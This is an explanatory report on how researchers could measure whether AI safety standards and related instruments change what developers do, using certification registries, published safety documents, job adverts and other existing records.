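# Tracking whether AI safety standards change what developers do, using linked administrative and firm data

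## AI safety standards and the records that could show their effect

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or guidance, agreed on by a recognised body, for building, testing, releasing or managing AI systems so that they do less harm. Standards bodies and governments have produced many since 2023, expecting them to change how AI companies work, but there is no agreed way yet to tell whether they do. For example, if a standard calls for testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, researchers would need to find records that show whether firms test more than they would have without the standard.

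The most direct evidence would be a firm's own test logs, with dates, methods and results, but outsiders seldom see them. Researchers can instead use indicators, which are data that stand in for a practice they cannot observe directly. Examples include a safety document in which a firm describes its tests, a job advert for someone to run them, a government contract with a testing clause, and a report of an incident that a test should have caught. An indicator can change even if the standard has not changed the practice. If firms describe twice as many tests in the year after the standard appears, they may be testing twice as much. They may also be writing up tests they had always run, or their newer models may be worrying enough that they would have tested more without the standard.

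The US government may have better records from its voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a reported 30-day review window, during which submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Files from such reviews could come close to settling whether safety standards change what developers do, at least for the models that companies submit. But the administration kept the framework itself private. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which the signatories were still asking for its release so that Congress could draw on it while writing law. Researchers outside government have to rely on less direct evidence.

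### Standards, certificates and law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Most of the recognised bodies are private associations. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main committee on AI, SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards at the European Commission's request.

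Company engineers do much of the drafting of AI standards, alongside academics, civil society groups and officials. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many. Some of the firms whose conduct a standard is supposed to change have helped write it, and they may have written down what they already did, which makes the standard's effect harder to measure. Outsiders also cannot always tell how a standard was drafted. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this problem with the European Commission in November, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

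ISO's definition of a standard excludes guidance from public agencies, and NIST's presentation also separates standards from the voluntary guidelines that agencies write for private companies. The distinction matters less for measuring effects, because guidance can change what firms do, or fail to, in much the same way as a consensus standard. A broader definition that includes guidance is therefore more useful here.

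A company that follows a standard can say so itself or pay for certification, a written statement by an independent body that the company meets the standard. Certification bodies earn their fees from the firms they inspect, which is one reason for accreditation, the official recognition that a certification body is competent to certify. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. A certificate is good evidence of adoption, meaning a firm's declared or certified use of a standard. It is weaker evidence of developer practice, meaning how the firm builds, tests, releases and monitors its models, because auditors read documents and interview staff over a limited period and do not watch the daily work.

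The consequences of ignoring a standard depend on the law around it. A firm that ignores a purely voluntary standard breaks no law, though a customer may require the standard in a contract. The EU has an intermediate arrangement, in which the Commission can request a standard to support a law and then cite the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with legal effect. A firm that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators presume that the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A firm may choose another route, but it then has to show that it complies.

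A company commitment is a public promise, and the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation. A law binds every firm within its scope, so when firms change their conduct after a new law, standards on the same subject may not have contributed to the change.

### Six instruments in force or on the way

According to NIST, people in the field sometimes regard ISO/IEC 42001 as SC 42's flagship standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. A firm can be certified to the standard, but it sets no criteria that a particular model must meet.

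The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that covers similar ground to ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST does not certify firms that follow it. The overlap is deliberate. NIST listed a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards it wanted to align the framework with, and consensus standards now cite the framework. A firm that adopts one has done part of the work for the other, so it will be hard to tell which one changed what the firm does.

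The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI. An amending regulation pushed back the deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An October 2026 version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Firms can therefore follow EN 18286 for more than a year before the duties it helps them meet apply.

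The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until harmonised standards exist, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity. Parts of the code are specific enough to look for in records. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, describes Commitment 8, which requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A researcher could check the frameworks for the allocation and look for the roles in job adverts. Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act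 rules and transparency requirements* (2026), so fear of penalties could also explain what signatories do from that date.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 into law on 29 September 2025. Days earlier, the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported that the bill would require AI companies to keep security protocols, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. The law therefore produces evidence about standards, but it is also a separate possible cause of changes in what developers do.

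The newest of the six is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although President Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

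Under deadlines set in December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they will aim to have the board committee meet by the January deadline.

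These "minimum internal standards" are company rules, and they count as standards in the sense above only if a recognised body agrees on them. The auditors also leave fewer records than certification bodies do. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline and that their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. In January a researcher may be able to count the companies that have hired an auditor but still not know what any auditor found.

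| Instrument | Whom it covers | Does it bind? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems | No; certification is optional | December 2023 (publication) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | No | January 2023 (publication) |
| EU harmonised standards, beginning with EN 18286 | For EN 18286, providers of high-risk AI systems | No, but following one gives a presumption of conformity with the law | October 2026 (announcement of citation); duties for standalone systems from 2 December 2027 |
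| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers that sign; the safety chapter concerns only the models with the most serious risks | No, but the Act behind it does | July 2025 (publication); enforcement of the Act from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
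| White House accord | The six signatories | No | 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The groups in the second column differ widely. A hospital software firm may need EN 18286 but fall outside SB 53, while the accord covers only six companies. Any study must first specify which instrument it examines and which firms that instrument could have affected. The thresholds in SB 53 may help identify those firms, since they separate developers with a duty from otherwise similar developers without one.

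### Why use records that already exist

Administrative data are records that an organisation makes to run a programme rather than for research, such as contracts, payroll reports and registrations. Firm data are records that companies produce while doing business, such as safety documents and job adverts. Patents have features of both, since a firm writes the application and a government office examines, dates and files it.

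The simplest argument for using existing records is cost. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report that NIST published in January, Julia Lane (2026), a professor emerita at New York University, notes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while evaluations using existing data can be quite cheap. She cites the task force that planned a national computing resource for AI researchers, which recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation, against a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That is only a little over 1 per cent of the budget, but a committee that writes a single standard is unlikely to have $5 million a year to find out whether it worked.

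Old records also cover the period before the standard. An archive of job adverts from 2021 shows whom AI companies were trying to hire before NIST published its framework. A survey that starts in 2026 can only rely on people's memories of that period, and many of those people will have changed employers.

Administrative data are also less prone to self-serving bias than questionnaires. A company asked about its compliance has an obvious reason to give a flattering answer, or none, whereas the clerk who enters a contract in a register has no stake in what a researcher later concludes from it. Firm data have this advantage less consistently, because a company writes its safety documents knowing that regulators, customers and journalists will read them. Both kinds of data also omit whatever their makers had no need to write down. A contract register may show that an agency paid for testing but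 not how thorough the testing was.

### The missing method

Lane reports that there is no formal or shared method for measuring the impact of standards development on innovation and trust. In February 2024, NIST's outside advisers had recommended a project to define objectives and metrics for the value of standards. Lane found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it is descriptive. She attributes this partly to poor data and partly to a habit of treating the publication of a standard as the achievement. The literature on standards for emerging technologies is even smaller.

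People count the laboratories accredited for a test procedure, the products with certificates and the regulations that cite a standard. Lane suggests such counts for tracking implementation, and purchases, downloads and citations as possible signals of adoption. None of these figures shows what firms would have done without the standard. Lane's own proposal starts from an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to reach its goals. It is a concept paper whose approach no one has yet applied to standards, and it carries a NIST disclaimer that it does not necessarily express the agency's views.

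A model evaluation tests an AI system, for example on whether it will help a novice make a pathogen or how often it gets medical questions wrong. An evaluation of a standard examines what organisations do and tries to establish how much of it the standard caused. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many of the standards concern model evaluation, but their results can differ. Every model on the market might pass its tests because developers were already careful, in which case the standard had little effect. A standard might also double the amount of testing in a year when models became so much more capable that the remaining danger still rose. Results from model tests can therefore inform a study of a standard, but they cannot replace it.

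AI standards are arriving late, which makes their effects harder to measure. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said in May 2026 that the standards community had barely worked out how to measure and assure older predictive systems, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*. Companies have meanwhile been releasing far more powerful models and settling into their own testing habits, so the first standard on a subject may arrive after most of the change has happened. But in March 2026 NIST was still preparing a draft on testing and evaluation to hand to the standards bodies, and SC 42 was working on a series on AI testing, including two parts on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. If a text is still unpublished, researchers can record what firms do before it appears.

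## Stating what a standard should change

Researchers who want to measure a standard's effect have to say beforehand what they expect it to change, ideally specifying the firms, the practice, the record and a deadline. For example, they might predict that, within a year of publication, the share of new models with a reported danger test before release will rise by at least 20 percentage points more among firms that the standard covers than among similar firms outside its scope. If the share then rises by 5 points in both groups, the prediction has failed, even if many people downloaded the standard. "The standard improved testing" is no use as a hypothesis, because almost any movement in the records could support it.

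A standard lists requirements but does not include a prediction of how much firms will change to meet them. Someone has to make that prediction, and Lane's NIST report offers a structure for doing so.

### From inputs to goals

Lane's starting point, an explicit account of how a standard should reach its goals, is what evaluators call a theory of change. She divides it into five steps:

1. Inputs are the resources that a standards committee draws on, such as experts' time, existing research and earlier standards.
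2. Activities are the committee's work in turning those resources into a text.
3. Outputs are the finished standards.
4. Outcomes are the early results, above all whether organisations adopt the standard.
5. Goals are the results that people ultimately want, such as faster innovation, lower costs and AI systems that deserve trust.

The standards body controls everything up to the finished text. What happens afterwards depends on companies, their customers and regulators.

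She gives two versions of the three questions that a theory of change should answer. When planning, people should ask what the goals are, what outcomes they expect, and which inputs, activities and outputs will lead to them. When evaluating, they should ask what outcomes the intervention sought and achieved and by what means, which elements worked and for whom, and what to change next time. Asking "for whom" matters for AI standards because a testing requirement might change nothing at a company with a large evaluation team but a great deal at a smaller company that has never run such tests.

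A researcher could track hundreds of indicators of what an AI company does, and a theory of change helps to choose among them. *Sharpening the lens to evaluate interprofessional education and interprofessional collaboration*, an article about health workers, likewise argues that evaluators need a causal model to select the relevant indicators from all the conceivable ones.

Researchers also need to define the intervention exactly. *Process evaluation of complex interventions*, guidance from the UK's Medical Research Council, describes an evaluation of NERS, a Welsh government scheme, that began while the scheme's content was still partly unclear. The evaluators clarified the content with the scheme's developers, but by then they had limited time to develop robust measures of some key activities. AI standards are prone to the same problem because one requirement can exist in several drafts,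 a final text and a law that refers to it, each with its own date.

### Adoption as the early outcome

Lane treats adoption as the main early outcome because a standard's value depends on people using it. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, she said asking for standards will produce plenty of them but won't ensure that anyone adopts them.

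Lane concedes that adoption is hard to measure. Besides purchases, downloads and citations, she suggests surveys of potential adopters and published material that researchers can check against the standard's requirements. A download shows only that someone, possibly a student or a competitor's lawyer, obtained the file. Published material can contain much more detail about practice than a survey answer, but both depend on what the firm chooses to disclose.

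*Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane 2025), a draft from November 2024 that Lane posted the following year, relied on a single measure, the adoption rate, which can mislead. If ten developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and a new standard then requires it, all ten can declare that they follow the standard. The adoption rate would then be 100 per cent, even though none of them had changed anything. In the final report, Lane replaced the single rate with her list of signals and called for further metrics.

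She also changed what she was evaluating. One example in the draft compares sectors that followed transparency standards with sectors that did not, but the final report compares sectors that developed such standards with sectors that did not. If researchers evaluate the effect of developing a standard, they include the firms that ignored it, so poor uptake lowers the estimated effect. If they evaluate the effect of following it, they may credit the standard with the habits of firms that were careful anyway. Researchers studying AI companies could reasonably evaluate either, but they should say which.

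### Awareness, adoption, implementation and reduced harm

Lane's five steps do not separate adoption from implementation, which matters most for developer practice. It helps to distinguish four levels. Awareness means the people who could act on a standard know what it requires. Adoption, as before, is declared or certified use. Implementation means daily work changes as the standard requires. Reduced harm means people suffer fewer or less serious injuries and losses than they would have without the standard.

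A firm can read a standard and reject it, so awareness does not prove adoption. Measuring awareness still helps explain low adoption. Lane notes that better publicity could help if firms have not heard of a standard, but a standard that does not suit its purpose needs better goals from the start.

A company can also adopt a standard without implementing it. It might earn a certificate for one division while another division trains its models, or write a testing policy that its engineers ignore under deadline pressure. Conversely, a firm may run every test in a standard because its engineers or its insurer want them, without declaring that it follows the standard.

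Even full implementation of a standard may not reduce harm. The tests could miss the danger that matters, or the firm could find a danger and release the model anyway. Harm could also come from a competitor's untested model. If incidents fall, the cause may instead be better policing or a change in how people use AI.

Harm also takes time to measure. Lane reports that returns on investment in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to arrive, which is why evaluators often concentrate on early outcomes. She thinks the pace of AI could shorten the wait. But improving a short-term measure can sometimes work against the long-term aim, as the economist Susan Athey told a Stanford workshop in 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises her talk, in which she also said that researchers need short-term measures that predict long-term results. An AI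 company could, for instance, move its best testers from testing to writing longer safety reports.

### Feasibility and baseline

Lane advises evaluators to begin with a feasibility study, which helps them choose a design and a realistic comparison. For an AI testing requirement, the study would establish how many firms the requirement covers, which records survive from before it existed, and which parts of it leave any record.

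The answers may be discouraging. The people who wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act. With so few firms, a change of leadership at one could shift the average. A feasibility study can also take long enough for a frontier developer to release several models. For *Tuberculosis care*, researchers worked from August 2011 to June 2012 at a single health unit in Brazil to find out whether they could evaluate a tuberculosis programme.

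Epstein and Klerman (2012), in *When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation*, proposed a check to run before a full evaluation. Evaluators write down what should happen early on among participants if a programme is working, specifically enough that the prediction could prove wrong, then see whether it happens. Their examples suggest that funders could rule out many programmes this way without paying for a long trial. If half the developers under a testing requirement had published no pre-release tests after a year, there would be little point in looking for a fall in harm. Because the check has no comparison group, passing it does not prove that a programme works.

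Lane also wants evaluators to collect a baseline at every step, ideally before the standard takes effect, for both the firms it should affect and the comparison group. Starting before the first public draft would be safer still, because firms can respond to drafts. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, had already based an example safety framework on the code's third draft. A model released just before the rules applied is therefore a poor baseline, since its developer may have started to adjust.

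Researchers can still collect a baseline for some standards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft guidance on the documents that developers publish about their AI systems. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September and plans further rounds before it hands a final version to a standards body. Companies have been able to read the draft since July, so a baseline collected now may already reflect some of its effects.

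### Limits of the NIST report

Lane leaves the full evaluation method to others. Her worked case is data integration (combining records from different sources), with examples from health care, education and criminal justice. Her closest material to frontier models is a short entry on assuring AI systems in high-stakes settings such as military operations and the electrical grid. She lists the "rate of problematic consequences" there as a possible outcome but does not say how to measure it.

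She accepts that some evaluations will be impossible because there are too few cases, too many other influences, or too much correlation among them. A study of frontier developers could have all three problems, because the developers are few, face several new laws at once and learn from one another's practices.

Lane writes in one passage that consensus standards developed with their future users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust". She assumes here what an evaluation should test, and a study is only worth running if it could find that a standard increased neither innovation nor trust.

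### A testing requirement, part by part

Suppose a standard requires developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, using qualified staff, and to record the results. Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The table below splits the requirement into practices and gives each an indicator and an innocent explanation, which is a way the indicator could appear without the standard having changed anything. The delays are rough estimates, counted from the model's release, except in the staff row, where they are counted from the standard's publication.

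| Practice | Indicator | Source | Expected delay | Innocent explanation | Outside record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities | More new models come with named tests and results | Published safety documents | None to a few weeks | The firm always ran the tests and has begun to write about them | Yes, in the firm's own words |
| The tests bring out what the model can really do | Documents describe the tools, computing power and number of attempts that testers allowed | Published safety documents | None to a few weeks | Newer models can use more tools, so any test of them involves more | Partial: a description of the test |
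| Testing ends before release | The last test date falls before the release date | Published test dates and release announcements | None to a few weeks | The firm delayed the launch for commercial reasons | Only if the firm publishes test dates |
| Qualified people run the tests | More adverts ask for testers with expertise in biology or computer security | Job adverts | 3 to 12 months, or less if firms prepare from a draft | The whole company is growing, or earlier testers have left | **None** showing who ran a particular test |
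| The firm records the results | The firm publishes a summary of results | Published safety documents | None to a few weeks for the summary; the full log may never appear | A law requires the same summary | **None** for the full log |

Regulators can see some information that outsiders cannot. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets similar requirements for companies that sign its safety chapter. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and keep a detailed description of the evaluations for at least 10 years. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive material removed.

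A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. A report that arrives after the release therefore does not prove that the tests were run after the release.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish more. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must, by the time of release, publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details. The law also bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its safety framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a published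 claim is more credible than ordinary publicity.

The required summaries do not have to cover staff qualifications, and job adverts are a weak substitute because they show whom a firm wanted to hire, but not whom it hired or what that person went on to do. Expertise is also only part of good staffing. METR's example framework lists qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources separately, and a firm could hire excellent biologists but give them only two days to test a model.

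### Whether the indicator measures the practice

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure matches the concept it is meant to capture. Lane's example is systematic errors in AI systems, which can come from statistics, people or the wider organisation. A single error count may miss some of these errors, and a measure that works for one industry may fail in another.

In the testing example, the concept is how well a developer finds out what its model can do. The number of tests listed in a safety document is easy to count but may be a poor measure of this concept. A firm that ran thirty multiple-choice quizzes in an afternoon would score thirty times higher than one that spent two months watching experts attempt a single realistic task with the model's help, but it would probably learn less about its model.

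*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, is a more careful attempt. It starts from a clause of the EU code that requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It then checks what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, reported about one model each, looking for particular techniques such as varying how much computing power the model may use while answering. This comes closer to measuring the quality of testing than a simple count does, but a firm that tests well and writes little about it would still score badly.

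Experts have not yet settled what a good test is. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft about testing language models, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Researchers can still check their own indicators before relying on them. They could score the safety documents of a few firms and then interview the testers there, or compare the scores with a regulator's fuller reports if the regulator agrees. If the score rises at firms where testing has not changed, the indicator probably reflects a change in how the firms write.

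Before seeing the results, researchers should set their indicators, the scoring rules, the deadline and the size of change that would count as an effect. If a researcher tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of jumping by chance alone, the probability that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, so someone who picks an indicator afterwards can easily find a success to report. The danger is greatest in studies that do not assign participants at random, and nobody is likely to assign AI standards to companies at random. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about programme evaluation, describes even the more rigorous non-randomised studies as highly vulnerable to researchers' biases.

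A fixed list of indicators can go out of date. Samwald and colleagues require "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the tests needed to comply may be different in 2027 than in 2025. Researchers can keep scoring against the original list, add a second score using a list updated by a rule they set in advance, and publish both. Developers might also read the list and write their documents to match it, so researchers can deposit the plan in an archive that records the date and keeps the contents closed until the study ends.

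## Certification registries

Certification registries record which firms hold ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and roughly when they obtained it. Researchers have to link a registry to other records to learn whether those firms then worked differently. They have done this for older standards on quality, workplace safety and pollution, with mixed results.

### What a certificate record contains

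The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until it closed on 1 January 2026. In a rule for certification bodies, IAF (2023) listed what each certificate record must include:

- the client's legal name and registered address, and the location of its headquarters and of every site that the certificate covers
- the standard, the sector where applicable, and the scope, meaning the activities, products and services that the certificate covers
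- the certificate number, issue date, expiry date and status (active, suspended or withdrawn)
- the certification body and the accreditation body that recognises it

A certificate's issue date can be the date the certification body first granted it, renewed it or changed its scope. If a firm earned its first certificate in 2024 and renewed it in 2027, a researcher who looks up the record in 2028 may find only the later date and wrongly count three certified years as years before adoption. Certification bodies also have to keep a certificate's status in the database for only three years after a decision, so a certificate lost in 2025 could be gone by 2029. Researchers can avoid both problems by saving a dated copy of the records every few months, if the database's terms allow it.

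A company registration number is compulsory only where the name is not enough to identify the firm, for example because two companies share it. Tax numbers, websites and parent company names are voluntary. A subsidiary's certificate may therefore not show which group owns the subsidiary, which makes it harder to link certificates to other records about the same firm.

### How auditors certify an AI management system

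Certification bodies follow a general rulebook for management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the firm's documents, such as its AI policy, risk assessments and internal audit reports, and judge whether the firm is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the firm does what its documents describe. Before it gets a certificate, the firm must correct any major failure to meet the standard, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones.

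The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and carry out a renewal audit before the certificate expires. Because they work from samples, auditors might examine the risk assessments for only five of a developer's forty AI products.

A two-year-old certificate that is still active suggests that the firm has passed at least one surveillance audit, and a suspension suggests that something went wrong. The audit report would show much more, including which requirements the firm failed at first, but outsiders rarely see it. Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, holds in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that certifiers may not publish audit reports or pass them to third parties.

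Certifiers had no published international standard specifically for auditing AI management systems until July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. That month's standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 that, according to ISO (2025), help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. Accreditation bodies can also use it as a criterion when they assess certifiers. A certificate issued in 2024 may therefore rest on a different kind of audit from one issued in 2026. If later certificates predict better practice, the reason could be better auditing rather than anything firms learned from ISO/IEC 42001.

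### What the scope covers

A certificate may cover only a small part of a company. When Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, the certificate covered four of its more than 200 services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several developers; a workplace assistant called Q Business; a tool for reading scanned documents; and a tool for transcribing speech. A dataset that records certification as a single yes or no for each company would count all of Amazon as an adopter.

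The Bedrock entry can also mislead because Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, but other firms trained many of the models that customers use through it. A researcher studying how developers test models before release would learn nothing about those firms from the certificate.

A single brand can also hold several certificates. KPMG (2025) announced that its international entity had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had done so. KPMG therefore counts as one adopter by brand but at least five by legal entity.

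Many certificate holders, such as the accounting and consulting group KPMG, are far from frontier AI. BSI, a British certifier, awarded a certificate to Saudi Arabia's standards agency, which uses AI to help validate data in its laboratories. A count of certificates therefore mixes companies that train models with organisations that buy them. To separate the two, researchers have to read each certificate's scope statement and note which products it lists and whether it mentions developing models. They can then record adoption for each service, which is laborious but feasible for a few hundred certificates.

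### The first official count

ISO publishes the ISO Survey, a yearly count of certificates and the sites they cover. ISO defines a site as a permanent location where an organisation carries out work or a service, and one certificate can cover many sites. The survey also gives the counts for each standard by country and sector.

*ISO Survey 2025*, released in autumn 2026 by Global ACI, the successor to the IAF, is the first edition to include ISO/IEC 42001. It reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates and 5.25 million sites across all the standards it covers, as of 31 December 2025. ISO 9001 (quality management) had 1,611,729 certificates, ISO 14001 (environmental management) had 739,390, and ISO 45001 (health and safety at work) had 599,532.

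These figures put a rough upper limit on the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The three largest standards account for about 2.95 million certificates, leaving some 330,000 for all the others. A year earlier the others had about 271,000, according to figures in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the previous survey. Unless the older standards in that group lost certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 and the survey's other new standard, on compliance management, can hardly have more than 60,000 to 70,000 certificates between them. ISO/IEC 42001 alone probably has far fewer, since some of the older standards will have grown.

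The survey has only one year of data on ISO/IEC 42001 so far, so it cannot show growth until the next edition. Any growth it shows then may come partly from more certifiers gaining accreditation for AI and starting to report.

### CertSearch

The survey gives totals, so a researcher who wants the names of certified firms needs CertSearch, an online database the IAF created for checking individual certificates. The IAF requires all management system certifiers accredited by its members to upload their certificates. They had until 26 October 2024 to comply, and they must update their data every month and correct errors within two weeks.

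Some accreditation bodies pressed certifiers to meet the deadline, and the database grew quickly as a result. Less than three weeks before the deadline, UKAS warned British certifiers in its *Technical Bulletin* (2024) that missing it would put their accreditation at risk. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, reported that the database held more than 2.55 million certifications from 2,335 certification bodies, with over 1.4 million of them added during the 12-month transition.

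The database still has gaps. Under the rule, a certifier can stay out if national law prevents it from taking part, and it then supplies only quarterly totals. IAF also lets certifiers hide a client's details for national security or physical safety, or because a government requires it. AI companies with defence contracts might well qualify for this.

Germany is a bigger problem because its accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the upload rule. DAkkS warns certifiers that publishing certificate data without the client's written consent may be inadmissible under accreditation law, and it lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certification programmes it considers particularly sensitive. A German AI firm that does not appear in CertSearch may therefore still hold a certificate.

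If researchers treat certified firms that are missing from the database as uncertified, they put adopters into the comparison group and underestimate the standard's effect. Suppose certification raises the share of models that firms test by 10 percentage points, and a fifth of the comparison group has certificates that the database lacks. Certification then raises the comparison group's share by 2 points, and the study finds an effect of 8 points instead of 10.

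Researchers also cannot expect to buy or scrape a complete list of firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001, because IAF (2022) ruled out selling certification data and asked for controls on unauthorised data mining, to stop certifiers from poaching one another's clients. The database's founding principles also restrict it to the information needed to confirm a certificate.

Starting from a list of firms is easier. Johnston says subscribers to the paid service can upload a file to check many certificates at once, set alerts for changes in status, and connect their own software to the database. Someone with a list of 80 AI developers could check them all and then watch for certificates that lapse. This method is much worse at finding adopters missing from the list, such as a small firm that builds medical software.

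A researcher may get better access by working with a regulator or government agency, since the IAF principles make verification free for these bodies. There is some precedent for outside analysis of CertSearch data. *Elevating Quality Infrastructure for Sustainable Development*, from the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO), describes plans to use the data in a UNIDO index, but the index needs far less detail than a study of individual firms would.

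### Why the totals jump

Accreditation bodies can download survey totals going back to 1993, according to IAF CertSearch's user guide *ISO Survey*. Some of the largest changes in these long series have little to do with firms, which complicates using them to study adoption.

The number of ISO 9001 certificates rose 76 per cent, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. China's accreditation body had not taken part in the 2023 survey, according to a note in *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025) by Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. In 2024 China had 651,851 certificates, more than the worldwide rise of 636,140. If the 2023 total included no Chinese certificates, the number in the rest of the world fell by about 2 per cent.

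GlobalSTD's figures show the same jump in other standards:

| Standard | Certificates, 2023 | Certificates, 2024 | Rise | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 636,140 | 651,851 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 300,410 | 676,232 | 375,822 | 381,019 |
| ISO 45001 (health and safety) | 185,166 | 542,527 | 357,361 | 355,480 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 47,291 | 96,709 | 49,418 | 33,359 |

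China's return could account for nearly all of the rise in certificates for the first three standards and about two-thirds of the rise for information security. The exact shares are uncertain because certifiers with foreign accreditation also work in China, and the 2023 total may already have included some of their certificates.

Information security certificates outside China rose by about 16,000, but this is not necessarily real growth. The survey described by ISO (2021) relied on data that certification bodies provided voluntarily. GlobalSTD says the 2024 figures come from CertSearch, where uploading had become compulsory that October. Some certificates that appear new in 2024 may be old ones that certifiers had never reported.

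Comparing 2024 with 2022 avoids 2023, when China's data were missing. ISO counted 1,265,216 ISO 9001 certificates in 2022, so the total grew by 16.5 per cent over two years, or roughly 8 per cent a year. This rate is far more believable than 76 per cent, although it still includes any effect of compulsory uploading.

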